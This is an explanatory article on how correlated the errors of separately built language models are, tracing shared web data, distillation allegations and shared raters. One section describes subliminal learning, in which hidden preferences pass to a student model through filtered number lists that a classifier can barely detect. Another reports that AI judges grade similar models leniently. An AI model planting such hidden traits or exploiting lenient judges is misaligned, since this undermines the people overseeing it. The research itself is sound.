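# How independent are AI models trained on the same human text?

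## What it means for two AI models to be independent

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large collection of existing text. Many companies now build these models, which differ in design, training data and training method, but nearly all of them learned mainly from text that people wrote. Developers and users often have one model check another's work, or ask several models the same question and trust the answer they share. How much they should trust the check or the shared answer depends on how independent the models are.

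Suppose three models from three companies all answer that a certain bridge opened in 1931. If each model learned the date from a different record, the answer has three independent sources. But if they all learned it from one encyclopedia article and the websites that copied it, the answer has only one source, and all three models would repeat a misprint in that article. Someone who sees only the answers can't tell which of these happened.

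Opinions differ on which situation is the usual one. Some people think today's models amount to a few sources, however many companies sell them. Others think differences in design and training give the models real but partial independence. Some researchers hold that models agree because they have learned about the same world, so agreement is not a sign of copying. Others would count a system as a separate source only if it learned from something besides text, for instance through a robot's body. Testing any of these views against measurements requires a definition of "independent", which has several meanings.

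### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The developer sets the arrangement of these operations, called the architecture, before training begins. Most current models use some version of the transformer, an architecture introduced in 2017.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network processes text and predicts each next word or piece of a word. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the piece that came next more probable. Over trillions of pieces, the network learns grammar and facts. It also learns a fair number of mistakes, because the procedure rewards it for predicting what people wrote, including common errors.

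Post-training then shapes how the model behaves through example answers, people's ratings of its replies, and rewards for solutions that a program can check. Sometimes the example answers come from another model, a practice called distillation. This can pass errors from one company's model to another's, even when the companies have little else in common.

A lineage is a group of models that descend from one another through shared weights, data or training recipe. Most lineages sit within one company, but some include models from different companies. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) sorts 67 models into 21 families by provider and lists Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super under Nvidia, which built it from Meta's Llama 3.3. Anyone who asked both models for an opinion would be consulting a single lineage, even though the models come from different companies. Shared ancestry is a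 broader term for any common source two models learned from, whether text, labels, another model's outputs or starting weights. Two models from separate lineages have some shared ancestry if both learned from Wikipedia.

### Three senses of the word

In one sense, two models are independent if they have no shared ancestry. That standard is very hard to meet for models that learned from human writing.

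Independence can also describe the models' mistakes. Two models have error independence if, given the true answer, learning that one is wrong doesn't change the probability that the other is wrong. The definition conditions on the true answer because any two competent models will tend to agree just by being right. How much evidence their agreement provides depends on whether their answers are still correlated after accounting for this.

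Independence can also describe how models work internally. A network encodes each input as a list of numbers, called a representation. Two networks may encode the same sentence quite differently and process it in different steps. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) note in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that models can reach identical outputs through different internal processes.

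Two models can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose two students solve a geometry problem, one with algebra and one with a careful drawing, from an exam sheet that misprints one of the lengths. Their methods are entirely different, but their answers are wrong in the same way. Conversely, two thermometers of the same make work identically inside, but if their faults are random, knowing that one reads too high doesn't help predict the other's error. Separate ancestry doesn't guarantee independent errors either, because some questions are hard for any competent answerer, whatever it learned from.

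None of the three is the same as disagreement. Suppose two models from unrelated lineages each answer 95% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, with fully independent errors. Both are right on 90.25% of the questions and both wrong on 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5%. Now suppose two versions of one weaker model are each right 60% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.5 (0 means their mistakes are unrelated, 1 means they always make them together). They agree on only 76% of the questions. Counting agreements would therefore make the first pair look more dependent than the second, when it is actually less dependent.

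Even two runs of the same model can give different answers. When Chen collected separate answers from one model, which varies its wording and reasoning between attempts, the errors correlated at 0.80 rather than 1.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong, which keeps shared correct answers out of the count. With four options, and three wrong ones that are equally likely to be picked, two models choosing independently would match a third of the time by chance. This measure differs slightly from error correlation, which is the tendency of two models to fail on the same questions. On true-or-false claims there is only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong have always made the same mistake.

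Error independence is the sense that matters most to someone who wants to treat agreement between models as evidence. The other two senses matter because they give reasons to expect it. Error correlation can be measured directly only on questions with known answers, but people most want a second opinion on questions whose answers nobody knows. For those questions, one has to reason from the models' origins and workings, or assume that the correlation measured on old questions also holds for new ones.

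### What the agreement of two models is worth

Give two models a list of claims that are all false. Let p1 be the share that one model wrongly accepts and p2 the share that the other does. False agreement, FA, is the share that both accept, so that neither raises an objection. With independent errors it would be p1 times p2. To find it in general, mark each model's errors as a column of 1s (wrong) and 0s (right) and take the ordinary Pearson correlation ρ between the two columns. By definition, ρ is the excess of FA over p1·p2, divided by the product of the columns' standard deviations. A column of 0s and 1s in which a share p are 1s has standard deviation √(p(1−p)). Rearranging gives the formula that Gorbett and colleagues use:

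FA = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1))·√(p2(1−p2))

If each model accepts 10% of false claims, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.09ρ. Both models then accept the same false claim in 1% of cases at ρ = 0, 5.5% at ρ = 0.5, and 10% at ρ = 1. When one model accepts a false claim, the other also accepts it in 10%, 55% and 100% of cases, respectively.

Whether two agreeing models count as one piece of evidence or two depends on how correlated their errors are. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and the models also wrongly reject 10% of true claims, with the same correlation. One model's acceptance raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 90%. A second acceptance from an independent model raises it to 98.8%. If ρ is 0.5, the second acceptance raises it to only 94%, and if ρ is 1, it stays at 90%.

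A checker whose errors are less correlated with the first model's doesn't help if it is too inaccurate. In the example above, the model and its checker each accept 10% of false claims, ρ is 0.5, and both accept the same false claim 5.5% of the time. Replacing the checker with one that has a ρ of 0.2 but accepts 30% of false claims raises this slightly, to about 5.75%, with 3% from the first term and about 2.75% from the second.

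Two models also cannot share more errors than the better one makes. If one errs on 10% of false claims and the other on 5%, false agreement is 0.5% under independence and at most 5%. Even at that maximum, ρ is only about 0.69, because the weaker model still makes half its errors alone. A raw correlation of 0.6 between two unequal models can therefore mean nearly complete overlap, which is why Gorbett and colleagues also report ρ as a fraction of the highest value that the two error rates allow.

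### From two models to many

The hope that a crowd of models will be more reliable than any one of them has an old mathematical basis. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, studied groups that decide a yes-or-no question by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version of his result. If every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of each other, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 90% of the time, a majority of three voters is right 97.2% of the time, and a majority of five is right 99.1% of the time. If each voter is right only 60% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is still right about 98% of the time.

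The result depends on the independence condition, and keeping the voters apart does not ensure that it holds. People who never speak to each other may still have heard the same witness, think in the same language with the same concepts, or, in the encyclopedia entry's example, have sat in the same overheated room. Any such common cause correlates their votes, usually in the harmful direction. One voter's mistake makes it more likely that the shared evidence was misleading, and therefore that the others are mistaken too. The same applies to models that three companies train in complete secrecy from each other.

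Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that Condorcet's condition requires the truth itself, guilty or not guilty, to be the latest common cause of all the votes. In a courtroom it almost never is, because the votes share a later cause, the evidence that every juror saw. Adding jurors brings the verdict closer to what that evidence suggests, so if it points to the wrong person, a thousand jurors will convict the wrong person with great confidence. For language models, the shared evidence is human writing, to the extent that they were trained on the same writing.

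Votes with common causes can be treated as independent if we consider only cases in which those causes are the same, such as the same evidence and the same room. *Independent opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) distinguishes four notions of independent opinion, and which of them applies depends on the network of causes behind the opinions. But in some cases the shared evidence is misleading, and each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Condorcet's mathematics then implies that adding voters makes a wrong majority more probable. The encyclopedia entry calls this a tension between independence and competence. The more background we hold fixed to make the votes independent, the harder it is to assume that the voters are competent against every such background.

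A simple way to express the loss is the effective number of models, meaning how many fully independent models would carry as much information as the correlated group. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, borrows the formula from Leslie Kish, a statistician of surveys. Survey researchers have the same trouble when they interview several members of one household. Averaging k independent measurements divides the variance by k. If each pair of measurements has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (k−1)ρ, and so the group is worth

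k / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

independent measurements. Ten models with an error correlation of 0.5 come to 10/5.5, or about 1.8. As k grows the value approaches 1/ρ, which here is 2, and no number of further models with the same correlation will take it past that.

| Error correlation ρ | 3 models | 10 models | 100 models | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
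| 0.25 | 2 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the correlation between models is 0.5, expanding a panel from ten models to a hundred adds the equivalent of less than a fifth of an independent model, while halving the correlation among the original ten adds more than one. Kohli's panel of nine models was equivalent to about 2.2 independent models.

Kish's formula describes the variance of an average, not the reliability of a vote. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) analyzes majority votes. It assumes that each model's performance on a question is the sum of a component shared by all the models and a component of its own, both normally distributed, and that the model errs when this sum falls below a threshold. If the shared component is low enough, more than half of the models err, however many there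 are. The majority's error rate never falls below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where p is each model's error rate, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is now the correlation between the models' sums. With p at 10% and ρ at 0.5, this floor is about 3.5%. Three independent models with the same error rate would do better than any number of these correlated ones, since their majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time.

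### Why pairwise figures miss joint failure

Both calculations describe a whole group by one correlation. For the question of whether all the models will fail at once, that is too little information, and Chen proves it with an example of three models, A, B and C. Here it is spread over four equally common types of question:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One possible trio | none wrong | A and B wrong | A and C wrong | B and C wrong |
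| Another possible trio | all three wrong | only A wrong | only B wrong | only C wrong |

In both trios, each model is wrong on half the questions, and any two models are both wrong on a quarter of them. This is the rate expected for two independent models (½ × ½), so the error correlation of every pair is zero. But in one trio the three models are never all wrong on the same question, while in the other they are all wrong on 25% of questions. Three fully independent models with these error rates would all be wrong on 12.5%. An auditor who had only the pairwise figures would wrongly conclude that the models in both trios are fully independent.

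The same difficulty arises in a more realistic form with larger groups. Suppose 5% of questions contain a trap that makes every model fail, and the models err independently on about 5.3% of the rest. Each model then errs on 10% of questions overall, and each pair has a correlation of about 0.47. The chance that all the models fail is 5.3% with two models and still 5% with a hundred. Under the bell-curve assumption, with the same error rate and pairwise correlation, that chance would fall towards zero as the group grew. Kish's formula gives the same effective number in both cases.

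The rate of joint failure limits the accuracy of any scheme that picks among the models' answers. Neither taking a vote nor sending each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly can produce a right answer that no model gave. If all the models fail together on 5% of questions, no such scheme can be right on more than 95%. Measuring joint failure directly requires counting the questions that every model gets wrong.

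### Galton's problem

Anthropologists met this difficulty long before language models existed. In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), Edward Tylor tabulated marriage and descent customs among roughly 350 peoples and looked for pairs that occurred together more often than chance would explain. For example, he found 14 peoples among whom husbands avoided their wives' relatives and parents were named after their children, as in "father of Mary". Chance might have produced four. Tylor hoped to use such patterns to infer causes that applied to all of humanity.

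Francis Galton, who heard Tylor present the paper, objected that the peoples in the table might not be separate cases. If several of them had inherited both customs from common ancestors, or adopted them from neighbours, the 14 coincidences could come from far fewer independent events. Galton described traits from a common source as duplicate copies of an original (Bromham, Hua and colleagues, 2018, *Parasites and politics*). His objection is now known as Galton's problem.

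Treating related cases as independent can produce many false positives. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, simulated data for 236 nations with two traits that had no causal connection. When shared cultural ancestry accounted for 80% of the variation in both traits, a standard regression that treated the nations as independent found a connection in 36% of runs, compared with an expected 5%.

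The obvious remedy is to choose cases that are far apart. Anthropologists assembled a standard sample of 186 cultures for this purpose, avoiding close neighbours, but this helps only in part. Bromham and colleagues point out that the Maori and the Marquesans, both in the sample, still resemble each other more than either resembles the Balinese. Picking one AI model per company applies the same remedy and may also help only in part. Bromham and colleagues also reject the idea that leaving ancestry out is the cautious choice when a researcher has no reliable family tree, because doing so assumes that the Netherlands is no more likely to resemble Belgium than to resemble Zimbabwe. AI companies seldom fully disclose what their models were trained on, and treating the models as unrelated because that information is missing would be an equally bold assumption.

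Researchers who study AI models have one advantage over Tylor. They can put any question to a model as often as they like, and with enough money they can train new models and control what those models learn from. They still have to distinguish much the same causes of similarity that Galton asked anthropologists to distinguish. Two peoples may share a custom because they inherited it, because one borrowed it from the other, or because similar circumstances led each to it separately. Similarly, two models may share an answer because both learned it from the same text, because one learned it from the other's outputs, or because the answer is true and each reached it from separate, good evidence.

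## What separately built models inherit from the same sources

Two models can come to share a source at any stage of training. Their developers may have downloaded the same web pages, trained one model on the other's answers, or paid the same contractors to rate both models' answers. Some of these links are publicly known, but others are only alleged or guessed at.

### Text from the web

The largest shared source is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives billions of web pages and lets anyone download them. *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI's GPT, AI21's Jamba, Meta's Llama, Google's PaLM and Microsoft's Phi as models trained on parts of the archive. GPT, Llama and PaLM were also trained on Wikipedia and collections of books. Even robot controllers usually start from a model already trained on text and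 images.

How many pages two developers share from a common archive depends on how they select them. If each kept a random tenth, they would have only a tenth of their pages in common. But developers choose pages with filters. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the web pages behind OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), are the top 10% of a larger collection as ranked by an automatic quality classifier. Another developer who used the same classifier on the same collection and kept the top 10% would have exactly the same pages, and a similar classifier would probably keep many of them.

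Reusing ready-made collections adds to the overlap. Ai2 took the web pages, academic papers, mathematics, encyclopedia articles and code in OLMo 2's main training text from three existing corpora, one of them its own. Some of the papers had already come from another public collection, RedPajama. A team that reuses a corpus inherits its makers' decisions about what to leave out.

The proportions are also public for the newer Olmo 3. *SwaFlow* (2026) lists the main corpus as 76% Common Crawl, 14% science PDFs and 7% code. Wikipedia makes up only 0.04%, or about 2.7 billion of the corpus's 6.4 trillion tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes). Its influence is probably much larger than its share, because many other pages copy or paraphrase it.

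The SwaFlow team trained its own models on this corpus but left in the duplicate passages that the corpus marks for removal. Removing them would have affected 14.3% of the web documents but only 1.63% of their text. The two groups' models were therefore trained on almost the same writing, although different people built them with different methods.

Ai2 gave Olmo 3 a further round of training on a 100-billion-token mix of selected text, which *Olmo 3* (2025) itemizes. A high-quality subset of Common Crawl makes up 22.5% of the mix. Four sets of synthetic mathematical text, which a model generated or rewrote, make up another 8.5%.

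### What closed developers don't disclose

Most developers publish far less than this. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) divides models into proprietary ones, open-weight ones that anyone can download and run, and the few whose developers also release the training data. Outsiders can't get a list of the training documents from a model's weights. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 doesn't describe how the company built its training data. Closed developers generally don't say which pages they kept, in what proportions they mixed their sources, or how much of the text came from other models. Nobody outside the companies can calculate, for example, how much training text GPT and Claude share.

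When a model's training data isn't public, outsiders have to infer what it contains from the model's behaviour. One approach, membership inference, uses a model's responses to estimate whether a particular document was in its training data. *OLMo-Detect* is a benchmark for such methods. It uses Ai2's models because their training data is public, so the right answers are known.

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) found that top models from different providers often gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions. The paper suggests that similar pretraining data is the likely cause. That may be right, but hard questions can also lead models trained on different text to make the same mistakes.

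### One model's answers in another's training

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Some also openly distil models into those of other companies. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama that it had trained on answers from its own model, R1. A user who compared answers from R1 and these versions of Qwen and Llama would have been relying at least partly on R1 for all of them.

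Most of the other known cases are accusations. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of running over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude in some prompts to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. It also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

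If each of MiniMax's exchanges yielded 1,000 tokens, the total would be 13 billion, almost five times what Wikipedia contributes to Olmo 3's main corpus. But 1,000 is a guess, and MiniMax may have used only some of the answers for training.

In June, Anthropic made a larger claim, telling US senators that from April to June, Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had sent Claude almost 29 million requests through 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). It later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, but the two periods overlap, so the counts can't simply be added. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had sent live customer conversations through Claude and trained on the replies. If the customers received those replies too, someone who asked both Claude and Moonshot's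 Kimi for an opinion may have got both answers from Claude.

OpenAI has made similar complaints. In February, it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were harvesting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. On September 30, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort, first seen in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI accused Moonshot, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

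In a joint advisory on distillation that month, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further, accusing the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. They say, for example, that Moonshot used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, which is consistent with the K3 claim but doesn't prove it.

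The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. Both came out months after R1's original release in January 2025, so they could have contributed only to later versions.

The accused companies have said little in public. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. They quote Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a widely adopted technique and sees the accusations as an attempt to hold China back. Fudan University (2026) also objects that US companies are treating an accepted industry practice as theft. Researchers interviewed in July for *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s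 Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said evidence of distillation was lacking, and some pointed to Kimi K3's own technical innovations.

Anthropic bases its attributions on IP addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. This is fairly direct evidence that people at these laboratories queried Claude on a large scale. It is much weaker evidence of how far the finished models depend on Claude. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't quantify its role in China's AI sector as a whole.

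A developer can also train on a rival's outputs without querying the rival's model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes buying conversations from third parties as a route that is hard to block. This can also happen by accident. People publish articles, code and chat transcripts that a language model wrote, Common Crawl archives them, and developers train new models on the archive. If a popular chatbot often gives the wrong date for a bridge, rival models can learn that date from websites where its users have published its answers. Developers can try to filter out model-written pages, but most aren't labeled as such.

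### Raters, graders and tests

Post-training has common sources too. Many developers hire outside companies to find people who write example answers and rate models' replies. Scale AI, one of the largest of these companies, worked for OpenAI, Google and Meta before Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025. If the same raters, or raters with the same instructions, tend to prefer long and confident replies, several developers' models may learn to give such replies. How often this happens is unknown, because neither the outside companies nor the developers publish most of the ratings.

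Public datasets of preferences are easier to trace. UltraFeedback, released in 2023, contains about 64,000 prompts with several answers to each, which GPT-4 scored. Hugging Face used it to train Zephyr, which is based on a model by the French company Mistral, and Ai2 used it to train a version of Tülu 2, which is based on Llama. Both models could acquire some of GPT-4's preferences from these scores without copying its sentences.

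When one model grades a student model's answers during training, the grader's later approval of the student's work is weaker evidence than its accuracy on other models' work suggests. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude as such a grader. Suppose a grader catches most of a student's mistakes but accepts a certain kind of faulty proof. Training then discourages the mistakes the grader catches and rewards the faulty proofs. The student may make fewer mistakes overall, but the grader will accept a larger share of those that remain.

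Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, are another shared influence. Developers often choose the data and training methods that raise their scores, so rival companies push their models towards the same skills and neglect whatever the tests omit. Test questions can also leak into the training data, along with any mistakes in the answer key. Ai2 developed a procedure to remove test questions from Olmo 3's later training mix, but removing them doesn't stop developers from choosing methods based on scores.

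### Subliminal learning

A student can also acquire traits that the teacher's outputs never mention. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, follow much the same procedure:

1. They instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as cats.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
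3. They discard every reply that contains anything except properly formatted numbers.
4. They train a student, which is a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal. When the animal was the wolf and the model was Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% in the best setting that used the model's default instructions.

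Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait through a small weight change d. To a first approximation, this changes its outputs on any input, including lists of numbers, by Jd, where the matrix J gives the sensitivity of each output to each weight. Training the student to match these outputs moves its weights in the direction JᵀJd. The inner product of that direction with d is |Jd|², which is never negative, so the student's weights cannot move away from the teacher's trait and usually move towards it. This guarantee no longer holds if the student starts from different weights, because its J is different. Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to transfer traits between such models.

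Later replications confirmed the effect, but its strength varied between models. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, found a strong effect in Qwen, a weaker one in Google's Gemma and almost none in Mistral's Ministral. In every case, the student started as a copy of the teacher. Training on numbers from a Qwen teacher that favoured Donald Trump raised the student's mentions of Trump from about 0.06% to 78% of answers. Such data would be difficult to filter out, because a simple classifier could barely tell numbers from a teacher with a trait apart from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

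Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a training method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it usually weakened or vanished when the test instructions differed from the training instructions. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced it in a small model by training all the weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

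Tang and colleagues also tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. They compared students with controls trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows the share of students that were more likely than any control to name the animal, and the median gain among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
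|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the weakest of these results can't be explained by chance, but the gains between different models are usually small. The largest gains between different Pythia models often came after long training that somewhat damaged the students' general language ability.

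The barrier was weaker when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than the token it chose. A preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In 13 of the 30, a teacher made from a different model transmitted the preference more strongly than a teacher made from the student's own base model. Much of this transfer seems to come from the probabilities of the animal names. When Tang and colleagues excluded those names in one test between two sizes of Pythia, almost nothing passed from the smaller model to the larger. A company that distils a competitor's closed model usually sees only its text, not the full probabilities.

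Ordinary prose may pass more between models than numbers do. Tang and colleagues cite two experiments in which preferences passed between model families through prose that had been filtered to remove references to them. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a similar finding. In its own experiments with a chain of student models, a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly in later ones.

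Separate starting weights therefore give models from different lineages some protection against hidden traits, especially when one learns only from the other's text. Most of these experiments concern preferences, so it is still unclear how far subliminal learning makes models share factual mistakes. Separate weights offer no protection against information stated openly in the teacher's answers. If those answers give 1931 as the year the bridge opened, a student can learn that date whatever its starting weights.

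### Which lineages share which sources

| Source | Lineages that share it | How well documented |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM, Phi, Olmo | Developers name it; only Olmo's full data is public |
| Wikipedia | GPT, Llama, PaLM, Olmo | Same |
| Books | GPT, Llama, PaLM | Developers name the source; exact overlap unknown |
| Public code | OLMo 2 and probably most others | Well for OLMo 2; inferred for closed models |
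| R1's answers | DeepSeek's versions of Qwen and Llama | Well; DeepSeek released them openly |
| Outputs of Claude, GPT, Gemini or Grok | DeepSeek, Kimi, MiniMax, Qwen, StepFun and Z.AI models | US companies and agencies allege it; effect on the models unknown |
| AI-written web pages | Probably most models trained on recent web text | Poorly; most pages carry no label |
| Labelling companies | OpenAI, Google and Meta models, through Scale AI until 2025 | Customers known; most ratings secret |
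| GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback | Zephyr (from Mistral), Tülu 2 (from Llama) | Well; the dataset is public |
| Benchmarks as targets | Nearly all | Scores public; influence on training mostly undisclosed |

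## The case that today's models count as only a few independent sources

Some people think today's models amount to only a few sources because a model mostly reproduces patterns in its training data, and that data is largely the same across companies. In their view, it matters little that rival companies built the models with different architectures and weights.

James Betker made the first half of this argument without qualification in a 2023 blog post, *The "it" in AI models is the dataset*, when he had been training generative models at OpenAI for almost a year. He had noticed that very different designs produced the same images when given the same data and enough training. He concluded that the dataset alone determines how a model behaves, and that names like ChatGPT, Bard and Claude really refer to datasets.

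Betker was reporting an impression from many training runs and gave no measurements. He was also comparing models trained on the same data. Rival companies' datasets overlap to an unknown extent, and he doesn't say how different two datasets must be before the models trained on them differ too. Taken literally, his claim is consistent with four chatbots trained on four datasets being four independent sources. Showing that they amount to fewer would require evidence about the models' errors.

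### Algorithmic monoculture

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, explain why a shared source could do harm. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, much as farmers in a region may all plant a crop that a single disease can destroy. Borrowers whom one bank misjudges can try another, but if every bank uses an algorithm with the same fault, all of them will turn those borrowers away.

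Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even in normal times, and even when it is more accurate than what it replaces. In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool of applicants. They choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available on its list. A firm can have its own evaluators rank the applicants or use an algorithm's ranking, which is the same for both firms. Under two fairly mild conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the firms' own evaluators but leaves both firms worse off than if neither used it. Each firm still does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does.

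Suppose two firms hire from ranked lists of three applicants, only one of them good, and the lists contain random errors of a standard kind (the Mallows model). A firm's own evaluator ranks the good applicant first 57.1% of the time, compared with 59.8% for the algorithm. Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm. But when both use it, one of the firms hires the good applicant 87.3% of the time, compared with 88.4% when each makes its own list. If the algorithm wrongly ranks someone else first, the second firm can only take the next name on the same faulty list. A separate list would give it another chance to find the good applicant.

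The loss in this example is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there. Individual applicants may fare worse. In a simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Not all of that difference is harm, because some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job and good independent judges would have rejected them too.

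Kleinberg and Raghavan analyze firms that share one algorithm, but real firms can choose among many AI models. Their argument applies to real firms only to the extent that those models make the same mistakes.

### The same wrong options

The largest study of this question, also in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, uses answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm, which has 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, which has 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. Every pair of models on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on Helm shared wrong answers more often than chance.

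More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers. According to the study's regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies share about 60% of their wrong answers, and two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate share about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only 2 points. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the same gain in accuracy adds about 5 points, and a shared company or base architecture adds about 7 or 8.

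In an unusual case on Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Such close agreement suggests that one was derived from the other, or that both were derived from a third.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a different measure. They wanted a score that doesn't rise merely because two models are both often right. Their measure, called CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

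CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 36% of questions and both would choose the same wrong option on another 5.3% (0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 3), so the expected agreement is 41.3%. If they actually agree on 60%, CAPA is (0.6 − 0.413)/(1 − 0.413), or about 0.32. A score of 0 means no more agreement than independent models would show, and 1 means complete agreement. Where possible, CAPA calculates the observed agreement from the probabilities the models give to each option. Two models that divide their probability almost evenly between the same two options then count as similar even if they choose different answers.

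Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. On both benchmarks, the more accurate bands had higher CAPA scores.

They also found that models grade similar models generously. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, judging free-form answers without an answer key, rated the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct. But Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the same questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. Across nine judges, grades rose with similarity to the judge even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, and not only for models from the judge's own family. Picking a judge from a different company therefore doesn't fully remove the bias.

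### Questions without a right answer

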